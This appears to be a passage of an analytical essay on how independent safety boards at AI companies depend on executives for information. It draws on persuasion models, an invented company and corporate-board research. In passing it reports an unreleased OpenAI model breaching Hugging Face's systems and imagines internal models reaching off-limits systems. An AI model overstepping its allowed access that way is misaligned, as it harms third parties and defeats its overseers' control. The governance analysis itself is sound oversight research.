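# How independent AI safety veto bodies depend on information from management

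## What a consent body needs to know and who tells it

Several companies that build advanced AI models have given a board, committee or trust a say over their safety rules. Such a body is a consent body if the company needs its approval before taking a given step. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both have bodies with some power of this kind. The members judge proposals about testing, security and release, and much of what they know about those matters comes from the executives who make the proposals. It is therefore unclear whether a consent body can stop a harmful change if it has no staff, no right to inspect the company's records and no direct contact with its safety researchers.

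### Safety frameworks and who changes them

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its models and deciding when to train, use or release them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI. Frameworks usually set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon, and pair each with safeguards the company intends to have in place when a model crosses it. Companies adopted the frameworks voluntarily, though lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on them.

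Companies also rewrite their safety policies often. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in less than three years. Many of the changes are clarifications, and some make the rules stricter. A change loosens a policy if it permits something the old text forbade or drops a duty the old text imposed.

Proposals to change the safety policies come from inside the companies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and European rules, lists who may propose updates to it: an internal safety advisory group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief security and compliance officers, the general counsel and executive leadership, but no outside directors.

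A current case began the same way. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework. One unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, Astra, seemed to be reaching the framework's highest threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI said its new safety measures were tighter, and the rewrite may well make the rules stricter. But management decided the rules needed rewriting, and directors who review the new text will probably start from management's account of what was wrong with the old one.

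### Approval, consultation and notice

A body with a right of approval can stop a change by withholding consent. A consultation right is weaker because the company must hear the body before deciding but need not follow its advice. A body that receives notice after the fact learns of a decision only once management has made it.

Anthropic's policy contains all three. The board approves changes to the policy, and the company must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects members of its board, but the trust cannot veto the changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on Risk Reports, which are Anthropic's periodic assessments of the dangers its models pose, and then notify the board and the trust of their decision. But if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little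 to the risk that other developers already create, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report, so either can veto it.

OpenAI's arrangement is harder to classify. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a safety advisory group, whose members leadership appoints, reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) receives "visibility into processes" and can require reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision. Under the later governance framework, management presents material updates to the SSC "for oversight" and publishes them within 30 days, but the framework leaves open whether the committee has to agree to them.

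The power to reverse a change is more useful than notice alone, but it puts the burden of acting on the directors. The change stands until they reverse it, and by then staff may already be following the new text. If a change needs the directors' approval first, it doesn't take effect while they hesitate. Requiring approval also helps a body get information, because members can refuse to vote until someone answers their questions.

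Outsiders cannot always tell which arrangement a company has. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 25% for disclosing its governance structure, because the company's framework described the stages of a decision without enough detail on which bodies take part.

### Releasing a model and changing the rules

A body may have power over whether a model is released but not over changes to the release rules, or the reverse. OpenAI (2025) described the SSC's authority in terms of releases, saying that the committee oversees major ones and can delay a release until its safety concerns are resolved.

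A release gives directors a particular model, test results and a launch date to examine. OpenAI's framework also prescribes much of the evidence. Staff compile a Capabilities Report with the test results and, where the model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, a Safeguards Report. The Safeguards Report must set out the ways severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works, what risk remains and any notable limits of the information. A director who could not run any of the tests might still notice a gap in these reports.

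The same framework doesn't require a comparable file for a change to the rules. Anthropic's policy has a similar gap. When executives approve a Risk Report, they must pass the internal feedback on it, including criticism from staff, to the board and the trust, but the clause on policy changes doesn't require this.

Even with better paperwork, the main difficulty in judging a loosened rule is that the harm lies in future cases. In April 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI changed its framework to allow the release of a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI would first have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The change had no immediate effect because OpenAI had no model at that risk level. To judge the clause, a director would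 have had to imagine the model, the rival, and how OpenAI's executives would interpret the conditions with a competitor already on the market.

A rule that applies to no current model can soon start to matter. The April 2025 text also required extra safeguards during the development of any model at the critical level, again at a time when OpenAI had no such model. Sixteen months later, the company concluded that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point, and that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. The company halted one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the rule, since OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face breach. But if management had proposed deleting the requirement in 2025,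 the directors would have had no current case to cite against the proposal.

Even specialists who have the full text can find it hard to judge a change that loosens a safety commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development when it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but kept every safeguard already in force. Williams and Freund reacted badly at first, then came to accept the change after studying it more closely. They still thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, but they preferred an honest weaker promise to a strong one that the company would not keep.

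### Two kinds of independence

Companies usually present a consent body as independent, by which they tend to mean independence of interest, where members have no money or job at stake in the outcome. When the economist Ben Bernanke joined the LTBT in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its trustees are independent of management and investors and hold no equity.

Independence of information means being able to learn the relevant facts without relying on the executives under oversight. A body can be independent in other respects and still lack it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Boards Can Be Better*, written after a run of failures in the financial industry, described this as common on company boards. Nominally independent directors often depend on management for information about what they have to assess, including management's own performance. The article calls the gap between what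 management knows and what it presents to the board information asymmetry. OpenAI's directors made a similar complaint about their chief executive in November 2023. Economists describe the result of such a gap as a split between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over what is decided.

Having no stake in the company affects how a trustee responds to an awkward fact, but it doesn't help the trustee find out about it. Safety researchers may know exactly what went wrong in a test, but they often have salaries and shares that depend on the company.

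### Four sources of information

By default, a consent body gets its information from management briefings. These include presentations, reports and answers to questions, all of which executives choose or prepare. Since April 2026, Anthropic has bound itself to brief the LTBT regularly on model training, test results and safeguards. Briefings are easy to provide, and executives know a great deal, but they can leave out important information without lying.

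A body may also have its own staff, whom management cannot hire, direct or dismiss. They can read a long technical report between meetings and identify questions it doesn't answer.

Audit access is a right to inspect records, systems and models, either directly or through a chosen auditor, without relying on management's summary. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts what an auditor might see into four layers. From shallowest to deepest, they are structural information (policies and organisation charts), procedural information (internal reports and the design of controls), operational information (such as staff interviews and incident records) and technical information (such as logs, code and model evaluations). Deeper access gives better assurance but also raises the risk of a leak. An auditor limited to the first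 two layers would learn how the company intends its safeguards to work, but little about whether they work that way in practice.

The remaining source is a direct channel that lets employees reach the body without going through management and protects them when they do. Many reporting lines do not offer this. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. The board gets quarterly updates and is told promptly of serious confirmed cases, but the policy guarantees that a board member will receive a report only when it concerns the officer's own conduct. The process is also designed for reporting breaches, so it does not cover a researcher who simply thinks a proposed change is unwise.

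An internal audit team could supply several of these at once. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that the team should be independent of senior management and report to the board. It could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett also warns that senior management can capture such a team. Whether it counts as the board's own staff depends largely on who can dismiss its head.

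### An invented example: Larkfield

Larkfield is an invented AI company whose safety framework requires an outside organisation to test every new model before employees use it in their own work. The chief executive proposes to drop that requirement and leave the tests to Larkfield's own evaluation team. Outside testing before public release would stay. The change needs the approval of a safety committee of five outside directors, who own no shares. They have no staff, audit access or direct channel. They receive a twelve-page memo and an hour with the head of research.

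The memo makes three points, all of which may be true: outside testing delays each model by three weeks, the company's own team knows the models better, and no competitor has such a rule.

The proposal concerns internal deployment, Kwon and Casper's term in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) for making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Companies often run such models with fewer restrictions than the public versions, and with access to internal code and systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found it unclear whether companies assess these models as they do the ones they release. Practice has since changed at least at OpenAI, whose *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring. Kwon and Casper point out that users, journalists and competitors notice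 problems after a public release, but internal use produces no such signals. This is important for Larkfield's committee because nobody outside is likely to point out its mistakes.

To judge the proposal well, the committee would need at least these six facts.

| Fact | Who holds it | Would a management briefing contain it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What outside testers found under the old rule | The testers; the evaluation team | In part. The number of models that passed is likely; a finding that forced a late fix is less so |
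| Near-misses during internal use, such as a model reaching a system that was off limits | Security and infrastructure staff; incident records | Probably only if the incident was serious or already public |
| Objections from staff | Safety researchers | Perhaps as a remark that management consulted the safety team |
| Commercial deadlines | The chief executive; finance and product heads | Unlikely as a reason for the change, though the memo will mention delay |
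| Whether the evaluation team has the people and computing power to replace the outside testers | The head of evaluation and the team itself | Yes, in a favourable version |
| Which models come next, and what employees will let them do | Research leaders and engineers | In outline |

The right-hand column is a guess based on incentives. Someone asked to make a case in twelve pages will mostly choose material that supports it, though a conscientious chief executive might volunteer all six items.

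Similar gaps have occurred in practice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company's monitoring had concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. A director who had asked a few months earlier whether OpenAI monitored its models in development could have been truthfully told yes without learning of this gap. The same post said that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the runs being monitored, and acknowledged that tighter security had caused great cost and delay to research. Similar pressures could influence a proposal such as Larkfield's without appearing in the memo.

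Different sources would fill different rows of the table. An auditor with operational access could read the incident records, and researchers could raise their objections through a direct channel. The committee's own staff could check whether the evaluation team can take over the work. The commercial deadline is harder to learn from an independent source, because the few people who know it best are the ones behind the memo. Directors who also sit on Larkfield's main board might know the launch plan from other business, but members of a separate trust might not.

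Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem for regulators, who need information to carry out oversight but could compel its disclosure only through oversight. Larkfield's committee is somewhat better placed because it can withhold its vote until management hands over the incident records. But the committee would have to think to ask for them, and even if it asks for every incident of the past year, management still decides what counts as an incident.

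## What a veto is worth when the proposer chooses the evidence

Larkfield's committee can refuse the chief executive's proposal but may still have little influence over what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. In their terms, the committee has formal authority but may lack real authority. Someone with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but if she knows little about the options, she will usually approve what the subordinate recommends, because anything she picked herself might be worse. One of their examples is a board of directors and its management.

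In Aghion and Tirole's model, both sides spend effort learning about the possible projects. When the superior learns the facts, she picks the project she likes best. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's choice. So if directors learn the facts about one decision in five, management effectively makes the other four. Management decides even more when directors are overloaded, rushed or involved late. Aghion and Tirole note that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report.

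In the basic version of that model, the superior can reasonably approve blindly, because even the subordinate's favourite project leaves her no worse off than doing nothing. But loosening a safety rule may do real damage, so a consent body that knows nothing about the change has good reason to refuse. How much does management have to tell the body to get its approval?

### Management's evidence alone

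*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyzes a similar problem with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge initially believes that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. He must report the results of his investigation truthfully, but he decides how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run. By choosing the investigation that best serves his goal, he gets convictions in 60% of cases, even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

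The same method works for a consent body. Suppose that approving a harmless change is worth +1 to the body, approving a harmful one is worth −4, and refusing is worth 0. If p is the probability that a change is harmless, approval is worth p − 4(1 − p) on average, so the body approves only if p is at least 0.8. The body initially believes that 60% of proposals are harmless. Without more information, it would refuse them all, because approval would be worth 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. These figures are assumptions, not estimates for any company.

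Management wants every change to pass. It commits in advance to a way of reporting, for example by fixing which tests to run and what the memo will cover, and the body knows what that way of reporting is. Under the rule that suits management best, every harmless change gets a favourable report, and so does a share x of the harmful ones. When the body sees a favourable report, it puts the chance that the change is harmless at

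0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4x)

and approves if this is at least 0.8. Solving for x gives 0.375. With a larger share, the figure would drop below 0.8 and the body would refuse everything. With a smaller one, management would give up approvals it could have had.

Out of 100 proposals, the body approves 60 harmless and 15 harmful ones, so a fifth of its approvals are harmful. It gains 60 from the harmless changes and loses 4 × 15 = 60 on the harmful ones, which leaves it exactly where it would be if it had refused all 100 unread. This result doesn't depend on the figure of 4. If the loss from each harmful approval were 9, the body would approve only at 0.9 and x would fall to about 0.17, but its net gain would still be zero.

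The veto is still worth something, because without it all 100 changes would go through and the body would lose 1 per proposal on average. The threat of refusal keeps out 25 of the 40 harmful changes. But the body gets no benefit from the memos and meetings, whereas it would gain 0.6 per proposal if it knew the truth about each change. Its record would look respectable from outside, because it turns down a quarter of all proposals and every refusal is correct.

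Management may give less evidence to a body that trusts it more. Suppose the body starts with a 0.85 probability that a change is harmless, instead of 0.6, perhaps because most earlier changes to the framework were clarifications. This is above the 0.8 it needs to approve, so it approves without evidence and management has no reason to supply any. All 15 harmful changes in every 100 pass. The body still gains 0.25 per proposal, but it would gain 0.85 with full information.

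### Adding an audit

Suppose the body that starts from 0.6 has an auditor who examines each change directly, catches a harmful one with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If management went on reporting as before, an auditor with d = 0.5 would catch half of the 15 harmful changes that now get through, and the body would gain 0.3 per proposal.

But a favourable report is more convincing if the change has also survived an audit, so management has reason to give favourable reports to more harmful changes, up to the point where the body would start refusing. The body now approves as long as x(1 − d) is no more than 0.375. At d = 0.5, management can therefore raise x to 0.75. It presents 30 harmful changes as harmless, the auditor catches 15 and the other 15 pass, the same number as without an audit. Management can offset better detection in this way until d = 0.625, when it is already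 giving every harmful change a favourable report.

| Chance that the audit catches a harmful change (d) | Share of harmful changes with a favourable report (x) | Approvals per 100 proposals | Harmful changes approved | Body's gain per proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.375 | 75 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 75 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 75 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.625 | 1 | 75 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 68 | 8 | 0.28 |
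| 1 | 1 | 60 | 0 | 0.6 |

Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, derive the same threshold in a closely related model. They point out that when detection takes resources, the receiver should improve it only if the improvement would take it past the threshold. The threshold rises with the loss from a harmful approval. If that loss were 9, an audit would have to catch more than 83% of harmful changes before it helped at all.

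Their detector checks whether a statement is true, while the auditor here checks whether the change is harmful. At d = 0.8 this makes a modest difference, and the body would get about 0.23 under their formulas instead of 0.28. The difference is much larger if management can be vague. A sender who may say that the facts are "either zero or one" never has to lie, and Min and Ederer show that lie detection is then useless, however accurate. So an auditor who only confirmed that each sentence in Larkfield's memo was true might add nothing.

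The value of a veto also depends on whether an audit can show that a change is harmless. The auditor in the table can find harm but cannot rule it out, and management exploits that ambiguity. If half of all audits instead showed whether a change was harmful and the rest were inconclusive, management's report would matter only in the inconclusive cases, and the body would gain 0.3 per proposal from the conclusive ones.

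Even a weak audit of the original kind helps the trusting body that starts from 0.85, because management was already getting every harmful change through and cannot respond by hiding more. An audit with d = 0.5 raises that body's gain from 0.25 to 0.55.

### Adding a penalty

So far, management loses only the approval if it is caught. Now suppose that an approval is worth 1 to management, and that management incurs a penalty P whenever the auditor catches a harmful change that it reported as harmless. If the auditor catches such a change with probability d, hiding the harm has an expected value of (1 − d) − dP. An honest report leads to refusal and is worth 0, so management does better by reporting honestly when P exceeds (1 − d)/d.

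The penalty has to exceed the value of four approvals at d = 0.2, one approval at d = 0.5, and a quarter of an approval at d = 0.8. Once the penalty is high enough, management reports honestly and the body gets the full 0.6, even from an audit that would be worthless without the penalty.

A consent body may be unable to fine or dismiss anyone, but it can refuse later proposals. When reporting is honest, an average proposal is worth 0.6 to management, so at d = 0.5 a credible threat to refuse the next two would be enough. But the body would also lose the harmless changes among them, and management may doubt that it would carry out the threat.

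### Refusing whatever management does not show

There is a good argument that the body needs no auditor if management's evidence is verifiable, meaning that management can leave facts out but cannot lie about them. The argument comes from Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In Milgrom's version, a salesman decides which facts about a product to show a buyer.

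Suppose that outside testers score each Larkfield model from 1 to 10 for safety, and that management chooses which scores the committee sees. Management will show any 10. The committee then knows that a hidden score is 9 or lower, so management does better to show a 9 than to let the committee think the score might be worse. The same reasoning applies to an 8 and so on down the scale, until only a 1 stays hidden and the committee can infer it. In Milgrom's model of a salesman and a buyer, the buyer takes an attitude of "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

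A consent body should therefore refuse by default and approve a change only if management shows that it is harmless. If the argument holds, the body gains the full 0.6 per proposal without staff, audit access or a direct channel. Aghion and Tirole make a similar point in a footnote. If one of the possible projects would hurt the superior and information is verifiable, she can withhold approval until the subordinate has ruled that project out.

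Refusing by default can help even when management's evidence is only partial. In the worked model, the body approves at 0.8, where approval brings no expected gain. If it insisted on 0.95, management would still rather comply than get nothing. The share x would fall to about 0.08, and the body would gain about 0.47 per proposal. The higher standard is hard to keep to, because refusing a change that management's report makes 90% likely to be harmless gives up an expected gain of 0.5. Writing the standard into the body's charter might help members keep to it.

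Refusal can also do harm, which the model sets at zero. It leaves in place an old rule that may be out of date. A body that refused every imperfectly documented change could block a stricter rule that a new danger had made necessary.

### When the body cannot tell whether evidence exists

The disclosure argument depends on the body noticing that something is missing. Milgrom says that the buyer must be able to verify the claim "I have reported everything I know." *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) studies why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts. In Dye's model, investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news, so silence no longer proves that the news is as bad as it could be.

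In the worked model, suppose the trusting consent body, which starts with a 0.85 probability that any proposal is harmless, receives 100 proposals, and management has conclusive test results for 20 of them. Management discloses the 17 results showing that a change is harmless and hides the 3 showing that one is harmful. Of the 83 proposals without a disclosed result, 68, or 82%, are harmless. The body approves all 83, including the 3 that management knew to be harmful. If management had results for 40 proposals and disclosed them in the same way, only 77% of the rest would be harmless. The body would then refuse them all, blocking 51 harmless changes for lack of a test.

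A body that starts from 0.6 would refuse the untested proposals in both cases. It would block every harmful change, along with any harmless change that nobody had tested.

At Larkfield, refusing by default would work better for some facts than for others. The committee knows that the old rule required an outside test of every model, so it can count the models and withhold its vote until it has all the test reports. It has no such list of near-misses, so if the memo mentions none, the committee can't tell whether none occurred or the security staff know of several. A complete register of incidents, even one with only dates and titles, would restore much of the argument because the committee could ask about each entry. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, later found something similar in a model of financial markets, where firms disclose more when investors are more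 likely to know whether the firm has received information.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes the other facts are no better than the worst one he has seen, but he learns less than he could. Larkfield's short memo and single meeting would let management select facts in the same way without hiding that it had. The committee could take in more if it had its own staff.

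Management may also avoid producing awkward evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a version of their model in which the sender openly chooses an investigation, sees the result in private, and may conceal but not falsify it. The possible outcomes are the same as in their main model. A sceptical body can thus force management to reveal the result of every test it runs and still gain nothing, because management picked the tests. To do better, the body has to say in advance which tests it wants, which requires knowing a good deal about testing.

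### Talk that nobody can check

Much of what executives tell a consent body cannot be verified, such as an assurance that the evaluation team can cope. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled this kind of talk in 1982, with a sender who can say anything without penalty, whatever he knows. Here management wants approval for every change, so if certain words secured approval, it would use them every time. The body would then learn nothing from them, and a body that starts from 0.6 would refuse everything.

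Management does worse with empty assurances, which win no approvals, than with credible reports, which win 75 in 100. Executives who want their changes approved therefore have a reason to make their claims checkable. Even occasional checks may help. *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) models a receiver who can pay to inspect a sender's claim. In the receiver's best equilibrium, senders with the best facts make precise, true claims, senders with the worst facts imitate them, and the receiver inspects such claims at random.

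The 75 approvals also depend on the body believing that management follows its reporting rule. *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) points out that this is hard to monitor in practice. In *Credible Persuasion* (2022), the sender may depart from the rule as long as the overall mix of messages stays the same. Management in the worked model would gain nothing from that, because it values all approvals equally. But a body that sees only a few proposals a year can hardly tell what the usual mix is. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other form of communication would give the sender more than their model does, so management could get at most 75 approvals in 100 from a body that starts from 0.6 and reasons correctly, though a credulous body might approve all 100.

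### Honest error and shared goals

In the worked model every misleading report is deliberate, but real evaluation teams also miss things. If Larkfield's team honestly missed 37.5% of harmful changes, the body would be no better off than with a management that deliberately concealed them. Honest mistakes would be easier to remedy, though, because honest people don't respond to an audit by making more of them. An auditor with d = 0.5, whose errors were unrelated to the team's, would be worth 0.3 per proposal instead of nothing. Weak audits may therefore do more good against honest error than against concealment.

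Executives may also share some of the body's goals. If a harmful change would leave management worse off overall, because it damaged the company or because executives did not want to hurt anyone, management would report the harm even without an audit or penalty. The model applies only to changes that management would still want if it knew everything the body would object to. Many of these changes probably come from disagreement about how much risk is acceptable rather than from bad faith.

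What management is willing to say also depends on how far its goals differ from the veto body's. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose goals are far from his superior's shares less information with her if she can overrule him, because she is more likely to do so when she is well informed. Economists' models of friendly boards rest on a similar idea. Members of a veto body can get answers to the questions they think to ask by threatening to withhold their vote, but that power also gives executives a reason not to volunteer anything else. A body that only had a right to be consulted might get franker briefings, but it could not block the change if the briefings alarmed it.

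## What research on outside directors found

Outside directors of ordinary companies depend on management for information, much as a consent body does. Economists have data on thousands of these boards, so they can test some of the assumptions in models of persuasion. Many of their studies cover independent directors, outsiders with no business or family ties to the company.

### Why a chief executive may tell a tough board less

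In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira model a board that both advises the chief executive and monitors him, and does both better if it knows what he knows. Shareholders choose how independent the board is, and the chief executive then decides whether to share his information. The board uses what it has learned to advise him, and it also monitors him. The harder it monitors, the more likely it is to take over the choice of project. He wants good advice because he gains when the company does well, but he also likes some projects more than shareholders would and dislikes losing control.

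A board that knows the facts can choose a project well, so it gains more from taking the decision away from the chief executive and monitors him harder. The effect is stronger in an independent board, whose preferences are further from his. Suppose, with invented numbers, that informed advice is worth 3 to him and that he loses 10 if the board takes the decision. If sharing his information with a friendly board raises the chance of that from 10% to 20%, his expected loss rises by 1, which is less than the advice is worth, so he shares. If sharing it with an independent board raises the chance from 20% to 70%, his expected loss rises by 5, so he withholds it. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders may be better off with a board that is somewhat friendly to management.

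If a second source gave the tough board in this example an even chance of learning the facts without the chief executive, he would still keep quiet, because his gain and his loss from sharing them would both halve. But the board would lack the facts only half as often.

A consent body may have less to offer a chief executive than an ordinary board does. A trust that votes only on changes to a safety framework gives little advice on running the company, so the chief executive has little reason to tell it more than is needed to win the vote.

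### Outsiders help where information is cheap

*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) found that performance rose when companies added outside directors if information about the company was easy for outsiders to get, and fell if it was hard to get. This is as would be expected if outside directors depend on what they can find out.

Researchers usually struggle to tell whether a board affects a company's performance or the reverse, because a company in trouble may bring in outsiders to fix it. Duchin and colleagues addressed this problem by studying new rules that forced some companies to change their boards. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required every member of an audit committee to be an independent director, and the American stock exchanges then required independent majorities on most boards. Companies that already complied served as a comparison group.

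These figures come from an early draft of the paper, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007), and the published figures may differ. The data cover 2,897 companies between 1996 and 2005. In 2000, 36% of the companies did not meet the audit committee rule that was introduced later. Not meeting the rule was associated with a rise of about 11 percentage points in the share of outsiders on the board over the next five years.

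Duchin and colleagues could not observe what directors knew, so they looked at stock analysts, who also have to understand a company from outside. They treated information about a company as easy to obtain if many analysts published earnings forecasts for it, if the forecasts turned out to be accurate, and if the analysts agreed with one another. They combined these three measures into an index.

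The table shows what happened to the companies that had to change their boards. It also gives the estimated effect of raising the outsiders' share by ten percentage points, or one seat on a board of ten. Tobin's Q compares a company's market value with the book value of its assets.

| Cost of information | Change in Q, companies that had to change | Share return, companies that had to change | Effect of ten points more outsiders on return on assets | Effect of ten points more outsiders on Q |
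| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | +8% | 163% | +2.9 points | +19% |
| Medium | −13% | 82% | Close to zero | Small |
| High | −23% | 52% | −3.9 points | −31% |

When firms were not split by cost of information, the draft found no reliable effect of outside directors on performance, because the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. This may be why earlier research had found so little.

The direction of these results is more believable than their size. One extra outsider seems unlikely to lower a company's Q by almost a third. When Duchin and colleagues repeated the analysis without using the rules as a natural experiment, the gain in return on assets at easy-to-forecast companies was about a sixth as large. The years from 2000 to 2005 may also have been bad for hard-to-forecast companies in general, which could account for part of the gap between the two groups.

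The index also measures how open a company is to everyone, not what its directors could see. Even so, this is some of the best statistical evidence that outside directors' value depends on the information they have. An AI company's unreleased models are probably especially hard for outsiders to learn about, since few of them can examine the models. A consent body without its own sources of information might therefore do harm as well as fail to help, by blocking good changes it does not understand.

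### What directors' share trades reveal

Outside directors may know more than the theory suggests. Ravina and Sapienza tested this in *What Do Independent Directors Know?* (2010) by looking at how directors traded shares in their own companies. A director who knows something the market doesn't should profit from it. If executives know the most, the gap between their profits and the directors' roughly measures how much less the directors know.

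Ravina and Sapienza studied trades that directors and executives of American companies reported to the regulator between 1986 and 2003. After matching the trades to share prices, they had about 528,000 trades by 94,000 people at 10,654 companies. They compared executives with independent directors of the same company, and focused on purchases because people often sell for reasons unrelated to the company, such as spreading their risk.

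Executives' purchases beat the market by 12.1% over 180 trading days. Independent directors' purchases beat it by about 10%, 2.1 points less. At 30 days the gap was only half a point. Both groups tend to buy after the price has fallen, so some of the profit may come from buying at low prices rather than from inside knowledge. But the small gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that executives keep most directors uninformed.

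Ravina and Sapienza found that the gap varied with the number of provisions restricting shareholders' rights, as counted by an index. At the companies with the fewest provisions, executives' purchases did not clearly beat the market and the gap disappeared. At those with the most, executives beat the market by 21%, and independent directors fell further behind them. So independent directors seem to know least, relative to management, at the companies where management is best protected.

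Ordinary sales by either group did no better than the market. But independent directors earned abnormal returns when they sold before bad news that sharply lowered the share price, and around restatements, when a company corrects its published accounts. At least some of them apparently knew of trouble before investors did. Their trades cannot show whether they raised it with the chief executive or tried to stop it.

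The study also covers only directors who trade, which about half do in an average year. A director can learn that sales are rising, and profit from it, without knowing about a failed safety test. The board sees revenue in every set of accounts, but the security team may never tell it about a near-miss during internal testing.

### What boards do in meetings

Minutes show more directly how boards use their information. In *What do boards really do?* (2013), Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach used minutes from eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a substantial stake. A summary of the working paper, NBER's *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2012), gives the number as nine, with a year of minutes from each company and 402 board and committee meetings in all.

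According to the working paper by Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 67% of the issues boards discussed concerned supervising management. Management presented only one option in 99% of cases. Boards asked for more information or an update on 8% of issues, took an initiative of their own on 8.1%, and disagreed with the chief executive on 3.3%.

These boards did at least one of these things in 63% of meetings. But like a consent body, they could usually only accept or refuse management's proposal, and on more than 90% of issues they asked for nothing beyond what management had brought.

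The low rate of disagreement has several possible explanations. Most proposals may have been sensible, or directors may have lacked the knowledge to object. Executives may also have dropped or rewritten proposals they expected the board to reject, in which case the board had influence that the minutes don't show. Some directors probably raised doubts by telephone before the meeting. State-controlled companies may also differ from private ones. A consent body's voting record would therefore be weak evidence of how well it works. A count of its requests for documents, and of what it received, might be more useful.

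Boards may be more active on subjects they can judge without management's help. AlphaGalileo's *Firms with independent board members are more willing to challenge risky CEO pay structures* describes an apparently more recent study, which estimated the best pay arrangement for each chief executive and tracked how fast boards corrected departures from it. Companies with more independent directors corrected risky pay significantly faster, especially where growth was high or the chief executive was overconfident. Directors set the chief executive's pay themselves and can compare it with pay at other companies, but they have no similar way to judge the safety of a new model.

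### Other insiders as a second source

Senior employees below the chief executive know a lot about a company, and some of them sit on its board. In *Inside directors, managerial competition, and the asymmetric information problem*, Boumosleh and Reeb (2009) argue that these inside directors improve the flow of information to outsiders and weaken the chief executive's control over it. A seat on the board can also make a manager more independent of the chief executive.

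Boumosleh and Reeb found more inside directors in companies where information asymmetry was greater. Companies with a higher percentage of insiders tended to have lower-paid, less influential chief executives and to rely more on accounting results to measure performance. The benefits shrank as the number of insiders grew. These are correlations, so the reason may be that weaker chief executives are less able to keep colleagues off the board.

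*Excessive Pay* (Romanek, 2017) describes a study of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed companies, between 2003 and 2014. At more than half of them, the chief executive was the only insider on the board. These companies paid their chief executives more than objective factors could explain, and were associated with lower profits and more financial fraud.

The study's explanation, as quoted by Posner, a writer at the law firm Cooley, is that other insiders see what the chief executive does every day. They can give outsiders details and context, which makes it harder for the chief executive to blame others for failures or take too much credit for successes. Managers who attend a meeting only to present are less useful for this because they are unlikely to contradict their boss.

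In *Do Insiders Hire CEOs with High Managerial Talent?* (Review of Finance), Kotter and Larkin also used the rules of the early 2000s, this time to study the choice of a new chief executive. They found that companies hired less talented chief executives when the rules reduced insiders' influence. Insiders had stronger reasons than outsiders to screen candidates for ability, and they had different information. Their information was especially useful when a candidate already had connections to outside directors.

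For a consent body, the nearest equivalent might be a head of safety research who is entitled to attend its meetings. At Larkfield, such a person could have told the committee about near-misses and staff objections that the memo left out. But an insider who opposes a proposal still works for the person who made it. Insiders have some protection if they sit on the board, but almost none if they attend by an invitation that the chief executive can withdraw. They may also share management's wish to release a model soon.

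### Whether companies open up when outsiders arrive

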